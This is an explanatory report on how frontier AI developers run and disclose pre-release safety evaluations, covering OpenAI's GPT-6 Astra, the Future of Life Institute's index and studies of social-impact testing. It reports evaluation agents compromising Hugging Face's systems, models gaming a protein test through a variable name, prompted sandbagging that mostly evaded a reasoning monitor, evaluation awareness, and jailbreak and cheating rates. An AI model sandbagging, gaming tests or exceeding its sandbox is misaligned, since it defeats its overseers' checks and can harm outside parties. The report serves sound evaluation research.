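# Safety evaluations at frontier AI developers: what they cover, how far they share standards, and what is disclosed

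## How developers test a model before release and what they publish

A small group of companies builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in China. Before releasing a new model, most of the leading developers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. They usually publish the results in a document called a system card, model card or safety report. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) call all of these *model reports* in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the model report for a model that the company released on 3 September 2026. The developer writes the report itself and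 chooses most of what goes into it.

In a *safety framework*, a developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections should apply. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. The next threshold, "Critical", includes the ability to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development, according to the policy text in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*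 (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### From first tests to release

The testing of GPT-6 Astra is easy to follow because OpenAI publicly dated most of the steps. OpenAI first ran *dangerous capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as writing code that breaks into a web browser. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its tests, slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

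Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI distrusted the score because Astra's training data might have included these flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw but succeeded with a different one it recalled from memory. The company therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. It placed Astra at High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

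Scores like these depend on *elicitation*, testers' efforts to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. On ExploitBench, OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt ran the attacker's code. OpenAI still describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts or further training might improve them. Because refusals can also hide a model's ability, developers often test a *helpful-only model*, a version without refusal training. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested how well a helpful-only version of Astra could rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and it reached 83% of the published performance.

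Once a model has crossed a threshold, developers turn to *safeguards*, measures to prevent misuse such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, or limits on access. OpenAI used all three for Astra, and at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Developers check some of these measures with *refusal evaluations*, which test whether a model, or the product built on it, declines harmful requests. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

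That 91.5% is *refusal evidence*, meaning a result offered to show that a model or its filters will not give harmful help, whatever the model is able to do. *Capability evidence* is about what the model can or cannot do, whether or not it would agree to do it. One example is Astra's scores on four biology tests for the Critical level, which all fell short of the mark OpenAI had set. Developers can use capability evidence to argue for release on the grounds that the model cannot do the harm, and refusal evidence to argue that it will not. The second argument holds only while nobody gets past the safeguards.

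OpenAI also arranged *external testing*, in which organisations other than the developer test a model. SecureBio tested Astra on biology, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how it behaved in simulated cyber challenges. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI systems, had three days to test Astra's honesty. Each organisation produced its own results. In an *independent review*, by contrast, an outsider checks whether the developer's own tests were sound and whether its conclusions follow. For example, a virologist might re-mark OpenAI's biology tests and judge whether "High but not Critical" was the right reading.

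OpenAI's staff were already using Astra before its release, for example as a coding agent. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own model, often before public release. A Critical model needs safeguards at this stage too, so OpenAI required Astra to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it, and then restricted its use for an initial period. The company had reason for caution because, earlier that summer, agents running one of its cyber evaluations had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards.

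OpenAI made the release decision itself. Its leadership can override the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, recommends removing that power. OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it published the model report on the day of release. By 29 September it had amended the report on three dates, in one case to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

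### What each kind of test can show

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body of large developers, separates tests of a model's maximum ability, run before safeguards go on, from tests of the safeguards themselves. Format is a separate choice, and it limits what a result can mean. The four biology tests that OpenAI used for its High threshold are all sets of questions, two multiple-choice and two open:

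| Test | Format | OpenAI's mark, from human experts | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 multiple-choice questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 open questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 open questions | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

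Multiple-choice questions make it easy to mark answers and compare models. Each virology question describes a laboratory problem, followed by four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. Small differences in format can change how models compare. Reed and colleagues found that two older OpenAI models, o1 and o3, both scored 59% when each question had a single correct answer, so o3 appeared no better than o1. When the models had to pick all the true statements, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

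Open-ended questions give the model no list of answers to choose from. OpenAI converted its 108 ProtocolQA questions from multiple choice because written answers are harder to produce and closer to real work, and this was the only one of the four tests on which Astra scored below the expert baseline. Human experts or another model must grade written answers, so the result depends partly on the quality of the grading. Both formats test what a model knows about laboratory work and how well it reasons about it, but not whether a person with the model's advice could do the work in a laboratory.

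How testers score refusals can by itself decide a test's outcome. On the tacit-knowledge questions, Astra's raw score fell well short of the mark, but the model cleared it once OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which the company does to get a cautious upper estimate. SecureBio excludes refused questions instead, so two careful testers can report different figures for the same model on the same test.

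In a third format, the model uses tools to carry out a task. OpenAI gave Astra a programming environment, web search, and data on 5,000 variants of a virus shell, including laboratory measurements of how well each one packaged. It then asked the model to predict the measurements for 1,100 more variants. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the actual measurements, against a benchmark of 0.600. Such tasks are closer to research than a quiz is, but the model can sometimes take shortcuts. In a protein test that OpenAI has retired, the model was not supposed to know how many of five candidates were genuine. Some interim versions of the model worked out the number from a variable whose name contained "single_true".

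A numerical mark of this kind is only a proxy for the capability threshold, which the framework states in words. OpenAI chose the marks for its three newest biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting them is difficult. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes companies' thresholds across the industry as ad hoc and thinly justified.

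In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. They try to break the model's safeguards or use the model to pursue a harmful goal, following whatever approach looks promising rather than a fixed list of questions. This method is good at finding dangers that nobody had thought to include in a benchmark. One success shows that an attack can work, but gives little indication of how often it would. A failure is weaker evidence, because other experts with more time might have succeeded.

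A *human uplift trial* compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, one group has an AI model and another has only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for making a pathogen. The difference between their results indicates the added risk. This format comes closest to testing what the High biology threshold describes, which is help to a novice, but it requires participants, supervision and time. For Astra, OpenAI drew on wet-lab trials it had already run, and it acknowledged that further trials might change its classification of the model as High.

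Tests are also weaker evidence when a model shows *evaluation awareness*, meaning it recognises that it is being tested, because this may change how it behaves. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was under evaluation in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Ability scores can also mislead if a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the spoiled answers. The experiment does not show that Astra underperforms unprompted, but it does mean that a low score is weaker evidence of limited ability than it used to be.

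### Where the practice came from

Model reports predate the worry about dangerous capabilities. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents stating what a machine-learning model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI published longer "system cards" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023. These described risks that outside experts had helped OpenAI look for.

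METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, at least twelve companies had a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. METR listed twelve in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the Seoul signatories without a framework included Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

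Twelve still looks like the right number of companies with published frameworks in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June, was still urging Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish a full framework, and the other five companies it graded were already on METR's list. Only nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, so the count makes the field look somewhat better than it is. Frameworks change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's at version 3.4, after four other versions between February and May 2026, so anyone checking a model against its developer's framework has to establish which version applied. Parts of this practice are also becoming mandatory as California and the European Union write frameworks into law.

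### Who compares the reports

Several kinds of outsiders compare these documents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade the companies. Academics, including the Stanford group behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and policy researchers such as Reed and colleagues do similar work. Zach Stein-Perlman, an individual reviewer, ran two websites that tracked the companies' practices and safety claims, both last updated in September 2025. METR compares frameworks and also tests models itself. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and calculated that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median. Nearly all of this work starts with what the companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute also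 uses news reports and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered in 2026, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

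## What nine developers test for and what they leave out

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares what nine developers have published about testing their leading models. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six groups, and the Risk Assessment group covers testing. Three of the six indicators in that group cover which dangerous capability evaluations the developer ran, how thoroughly it elicited the model's abilities, and whether it ran human uplift trials. The other three cover independent review, external testing before release, and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws in a system).

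### How the index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute chose the companies by their models' standing on Arena, a public leaderboard, and by their continued investment in leading models. It also made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions about matters they seldom disclose, such as the terms on which outsiders test their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not.

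The institute's staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets for a panel of seven outside volunteer experts, most of them professors. Reviewers graded the groups that matched their expertise, and each gave a company a single letter grade for all of Risk Assessment. The institute set no fixed weights, so one reviewer could give the most weight to uplift trials and another to external testing. It averaged the letters and kept individual grades confidential. It acknowledges that giving reviewers so much discretion makes the grades less consistent.

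Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for Risk Assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral received an F. On the reviewers' scale, a C means partial assessments, uneven methods and little outside input, while an F means no credible assessment. The scale also covers outcomes, with serious harms "mostly controlled" at C and "uncontrolled" at F. Reviewers therefore had to judge both the quality of a company's assessments and its control of harms in a single grade, with little evidence about the control of harms at companies that publish no tests.

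Small differences in letter grades mean little. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition to 2.28 in this one, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. Anthropic and OpenAI both had a larger fall in Risk Assessment, from B to C+, but it is hard to interpret because the companies had released new models, the panel had a new member and the reviewers were free to change their priorities.

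The panel is also not a neutral sample of expert opinion. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. This affects the letter grades more than the grading sheets, which cite documents and pages for most entries, so the sheets are more useful for finding out what each company tested.

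### What the companies reported

The table below summarises those sheets. "Automated AI research" means a model doing the work of AI development, "misalignment" covers models that deceive people or pursue aims their makers did not intend, and "manipulation" means changing people's beliefs or behaviour by harmful means. "Reported" means the developer published at least one relevant test, and "none found" means the institute found no mention of any.

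| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Automated AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | None found | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | C+ |
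| Meta, Muse Spark | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | None found | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Reported | Reported | None found | Reported | Only as part of misalignment | D- |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | F |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Testing mentioned, no details | One score, not offered as a risk test | None found | None found | None found | F |
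| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | F |

A "reported" evaluation can involve very different amounts of work. In cybersecurity, xAI used two existing benchmarks: a set of knowledge questions and a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench. OpenAI also used hacking puzzles, and had GPT-5.5 exploit known flaws in web software, attack 15 simulated networks, and search for new flaws in widely used programs such as browsers. Anthropic had Opus 4.7 reproduce known flaws across 1,507 tasks and try to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. With one try at each, Opus 4.7 also solved an average of 96% of the Cybench puzzles it attempted. Such puzzles no longer distinguish between the strongest models, though they can still show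 that a weaker model falls short.

Some of Google DeepMind's entries describe tests of an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is short and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro safety report for details, so the institute used both documents.

#### Automated AI research

Four companies tested whether their models could automate AI research, in different ways. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 problems from its own laboratory, including 41 real bugs from research experiments and 20 obstacles that had each delayed senior staff by at least a day. Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of research problems that each take a human engineer several hours, and left out the other two because they require internet access. Meta relied partly on MLE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions that OpenAI also used.

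Anthropic also ran tasks but did not base its decision on them. It looked at whether its models' general capability was improving twice as fast as before. It also relied on its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety framework, to judge whether Opus 4.7 could replace senior researchers.

All four companies concluded that their model fell short of the level that would worry them most. These results don't show which model came closest, because the companies measured different things against different thresholds.

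The institute found nothing on AI research tests for Grok 4.1. One reviewer said xAI's assessment had "gaping holes", and the missing AI research tests are the clearest example. The sheets list only one elicitation method for xAI, using a helpful-only model. The four higher-graded companies described others, such as longer reasoning and tools.

#### Manipulation

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind published separate manipulation tests. Anthropic tested helpful-only versions of Opus 4.7 on two simulated influence campaigns, one to discourage people from voting and one to deepen political divisions. It concluded that a human would still have to direct most of the steps. In Google DeepMind's experiment, people talked to the model, and the odds of belief change were up to 3.6 times those in a comparison group without AI. The previous Gemini model had produced the same maximum, and the company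 judged the result to be below its alert level.

The institute criticises Meta for omitting manipulation, but the sheets show the same gap for OpenAI. OpenAI's omission follows from its safety framework, which tracks three areas that do not include manipulation. Two reviewers singled out OpenAI for the broadest coverage of risks, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered more by the simple count in the table. The reviewers may have been thinking of the range of tests within each field, where OpenAI is strong.

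Meta's gap is smaller than the criticism suggests. It tested Muse Spark for social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) and reported this under cybersecurity. xAI measured how often Grok 4.1 lies or flatters the user. Those tests measure a model's tendency to mislead, but not how well it can change someone's mind.

#### What an empty cell means

An empty cell means that the Future of Life Institute found nothing published by the company, which may still have run tests. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it credits Z.ai with releasing the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final round of safety tests, but Z.ai has not described those tests. Z.ai also published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws that Anthropic used, but presented it as a measure of ability and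 drew no conclusion about risk.

The three Chinese companies also work under different rules. The institute told its reviewers that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the severe risks in the table, and that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things of them. These differences may explain why there is so little to grade, but outsiders still lack results to check.

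Mistral rejects the comparison. It told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because the businesses using them decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. In an AFP report carried by NDTV, the company also said the framework does not suit its approach. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times about the survey.

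The objection is partly valid for other indicators in the index. One covers measures to stop users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that gives away its model can hardly prevent that. The objection is much weaker for dangerous capability evaluations. Mistral can test whether a model can help with biological weapons before publishing it, just as a closed developer can. The result arguably matters more in Mistral's case, because the company cannot recall a downloaded model or add a filter to it.

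### Missing trials with people

None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial of its model in the table. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic relied on expert red-teaming, long tasks and automated tests of knowledge and skill. It had run two trials with the previous model, Opus 4.6. One examined whether the model could serve as a creative expert biologist. In the other, participants with PhD-level expertise had to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The Future of Life Institute found no mention by OpenAI of a randomised uplift trial since its report on GPT-5.

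The sheets appear to contradict this for Google DeepMind. Under biology, they list preliminary results from a "wet lab" trial, meaning one with physical laboratory work, in the column for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the separate sheet on uplift trials shows that Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, ran the trial with older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial randomly assigned novices to work on a biological threat scenario with language models or with only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated the trial and helped pay for it. Google DeepMind cited the early results in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, which is why they appear in the column for the newer model. The trial is relevant to Google's assessment, but its participants did not use Gemini 3.1 Pro.

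Reassuring results from older trials go out of date faster than worrying ones. If novices gained a lot from an older model, the developer should expect at least as much from a stronger successor, but if they gained little, the successor may still help them where the older model failed. Some delay is hard to avoid because developers replace their leading models every few months. Developers can make older results more useful by stating which model the participants used and how much stronger the new one is.

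Google DeepMind tested its newest model on human participants in a manipulation experiment that included a comparison group. The participants were the people the model tried to influence, not people using it to do harm.

The institute also found little independent review and little information about risks from internal deployment. Its sheet on dangerous capability evaluations considers only public releases, because companies disclose too little about internal use. "Reported" in the table therefore does not cover the weeks or months when a company's staff may have used a model before its release.

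### Harms that the tests leave out

All five fields in the table concern severe or large-scale harm. One reviewer criticized this as an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" that is out of touch with real risks, including death. The reviewer also complained that companies do not discuss how they choose the risks they test for. By 2026, families had sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they allege chatbots encouraged. A company could report tests in all five fields without having tested for that danger.

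The Future of Life Institute's own indicator has a similar focus, giving priority to weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI and deception. The institute's rationale is that market forces often address more routine risks, while rare disasters require deliberate foresight. The point about rare disasters is persuasive, because a company cannot wait for complaints to learn whether its model helps to start a pandemic. The point about market forces is harder to accept, because they did not protect the users in the lawsuits if the allegations are true.

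Reviewers consider everyday harms in another part of the index, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy, reported incidents and military use. The institute acknowledges that this part probably understates these harms, and it lists self-harm, effects on education and environmental damage among the subjects that are hard to measure. It does not count how often developers test for them.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) counts published evaluations on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. It covers what developers published with 186 model releases between 2018 and 2025, as well as 248 sources published after the releases, most of them by outsiders.

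The researchers scored how much detail each report gave on each subject, from 0 to 3. A report received 0 if it did not mention the subject and 1 for a vague statement, such as that the developer checks for bias. It received 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. For costs and environmental effects, the researchers adapted the scale to give credit for information about hardware and resource use. Two people independently scored 390 items to check that the scoring was consistent.

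Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for outside evaluations. The study's design probably exaggerates this gap. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for each subject, so those evaluations had something to report, whereas a developer's report received a zero for every subject it left out. Even so, the developers' scores are low, averaging 0.56 in the reports that companies published with their releases. Working conditions were the rarest subject, appearing in 15 of the 186 developers' reports (about 8%).

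Seven of the nine companies in the index appear in the study's main comparison of developers:

| Company | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Privacy | Working conditions | Average of all seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
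| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

This ranking differs from the index's. In the index, Anthropic shared the top grade for Risk Assessment and DeepSeek received an F, but here DeepSeek ranks above Anthropic. This is partly because of the information DeepSeek published about financial costs, where it scored 1.40. A company can evidently be thorough about catastrophic risks and publish almost nothing about its environmental effects. The figures average all of a company's releases in the study, so they do not describe its current model. Meta's high environmental score, for example, covers several years of releases.

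Environmental reporting has declined sharply. The average score was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven in the same quarter of 2025. Changes in which companies released models could explain part of the decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. For example, Meta published detailed bias results for its early OPT and Llama models but only vague statements with its latest release in the study. Across all developers, the trend for bias is less regular; the average score fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to 1.09 in the third.

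The researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers to find out why developers leave these subjects out. One said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business measures or are required by regulation. Another called the environment a "touchy subject" and said companies prefer to report nothing because they do not want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the motives fit the environmental figures, since developers had published such information before and presumably still knew how to produce it.

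For privacy and working conditions, Reuel and colleagues put more weight on the lack of reliable methods. If a developer leaves out bias testing, outsiders can do it themselves once the model is released, but they cannot work out the model's training emissions or what its data workers earned unless the developer discloses the underlying facts.

The study's researchers scored whether developers reported something and in how much detail, but did not judge how good the tests were. They did not include mental health as a subject or count effects on employment, since their labour category covers only the people who prepare data and moderate content. The study confirms that developers neglect several social harms, but it gives no figure for how often they test whether a chatbot might worsen a user's mental illness.

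Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports a similar result from a broader measure of openness, the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which the average company score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. Companies were least open about their training data and computing power, and about how people used their models after release and with what effects. The fall probably overstates how much any one company changed, because the 2025 edition added new criteria and new companies, including xAI, which scored only 14.

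### Developments since June 2026

At the start of December 2026, the Summer 2026 edition was still the latest on the Future of Life Institute's website, but developers had already replaced many of the models in it. In July, OpenAI, xAI and Meta released GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Later releases included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Qwen4 Max, which the newsletter writer Zvi mentions in *AI #195*. The empty cells in the first table reflect what the institute had found by June, and newer models' reports may have filled some of them.

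The new biology and browser tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra extend its work in two fields it already covered.

Outsiders have begun to publish comparisons that depend less on what companies disclose. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that the safety start-up Gray Swan launched in late 2026. The benchmarks include tests for manipulative design, ideological bias and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

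Open-weight models generally did worse, which makes it harder to attribute their developers' poor grades entirely to the design of the institute's index. Some closed models also did badly. In tests of whether a model cheats to get a high score, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it compares.

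## Four developers' assessments of biological and chemical risk

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each assessed whether a new leading model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its High threshold. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7 below its upper threshold, and Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below Uplift Level 1. Meta concluded that Muse Spark was probably high-risk without safeguards but acceptable with them.

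These verdicts are only weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the four companies set different thresholds, ran different tests and compared the results with different human baselines.

### Where each company draws the line

| Developer and model | Threshold | What it describes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Treated as reached |
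| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a threat with laboratory equipment and no human | Not reached |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | CB-1 | Help with weapons that already exist | Treated as reached |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | CB-2 | Help with new kinds of weapon | Not reached |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Not reached |
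| Meta, Muse Spark | Risk level before and after safeguards | High risk from the model's abilities, then the risk that remains in the product | Probably high before, acceptable after |

OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a person could do with the model's help. According to the policy text that METR collected, a "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the model's help counts if it goes meaningfully beyond the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because, if OpenAI instead compared each model with the chatbots already on the market, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model reaching the threshold.

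Google DeepMind defines its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk by how much harm a model could add. For the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), staff used published literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement to work out scenarios in which the model might help an attacker, then estimated how much harm that help would add. The company acknowledges that these estimates are highly uncertain because historical cases are so few. Under this definition, a model could noticeably help a novice and still fall below the threshold if Google judged the added harm to be less than severe.

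Anthropic separates existing weapons from new ones. Its thresholds used to depend more on who was getting the help. In the version of its framework that METR compared, the lower threshold covered help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the upper one covered help for state programmes with moderate resources. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold, so it applied stronger protections, called ASL-3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the same protections.

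Samadi (2026) reports in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that Meta first found that Muse Spark's abilities in chemistry and biology probably put it in the high-risk category before safeguards. Meta then judged the remaining risk acceptable for release in its Meta AI product. Its final verdict depends on how well the safeguards work, whereas the other three verdicts in the table are about the model's abilities. Samadi considers this two-stage approach unusually helpful to readers because it separates the model's abilities from the product's risk, but he adds that Meta needs stronger evidence for its safeguards as a result.

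Microsoft also has levels called High and Critical, but they may not mean the same as OpenAI's. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives a meaningful boost to someone with a science education who wants to make a known weapon, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's "novice" could be either person. The same finding about a model might therefore be rated High at both companies, or High at OpenAI and Critical at Microsoft.

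#### How Google's alarm stopped ringing

A company's conclusions can also change from one model to the next. Google DeepMind sets an *alert threshold* below each main threshold to warn that a model might reach the main one before the next assessment. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in 2025, was the first model to reach the alert threshold for CBRN. Google at first could not rule out that the model had also reached Uplift Level 1, but concluded after later analysis that it had not.

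Gemini 3 Pro, which came next, did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and about the same on a virology test. Yet Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold. Google had revised its framework between the two assessments to put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on ability in isolation. It considers the new version better calibrated, which may be true, since a high score on biology questions does not make an attack likely. But anyone who followed only the alerts would have thought the newer model was less capable in this field, when its test scores suggested equal or greater ability. Google kept its protections in place for both models.

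### Four sets of tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card covers seven biology and chemistry tests of the company's own. Four of them concern the High threshold and compare the model with human experts, though "expert" means something different from test to test:

| Test | People who set the baseline | Mark | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Median expert in the field | 22.1% | Above |
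| ProtocolQA | Consensus of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Consensus of experts | 80% | Below, with refusals excluded |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th-percentile expert out of 12 with PhDs | 36.4% | Shown only in a chart |

Beating the median expert is much easier than beating a consensus answer, which combines the knowledge of several people. The TroubleshootingBench baseline was probably the hardest of these to build. OpenAI asked scientists to write out 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves, and to change several steps if a protocol came from a publication. For each protocol they wrote three questions, each about a realistic mistake that makes the experiment fail. Twelve other experts then took the test. With twelve people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so the baseline could easily have been different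 if OpenAI had recruited someone else.

The other three tests were meant to detect more advanced abilities. In one, GPT-5.5 had to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins. Its designs beat those of a freely available program 13.82% of the time, below the 80% that OpenAI had set as significant. In another, the model had to distinguish working protein designs from similar ones that fail. It succeeded on 0.4% of problems, below the 50% level of concern. The third measured general knowledge of biochemistry. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, which was 1.35 percentage points above its predecessor. OpenAI had decided beforehand to investigate a jump of 30%.

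Google DeepMind mainly compared its model with the internet. In red-teaming Gemini 3 Pro, experts divided attack scenarios into stages, summarised what a person could find online for each one, and then tried to get something better out of the model. Google concluded that the model mostly saved time, because its answers were usually accurate but added little to what was already online. In biology and chemistry, Google found that the answers lacked the detail an attacker would need. In the nuclear field, they were accurate and actionable but again contained little new information.

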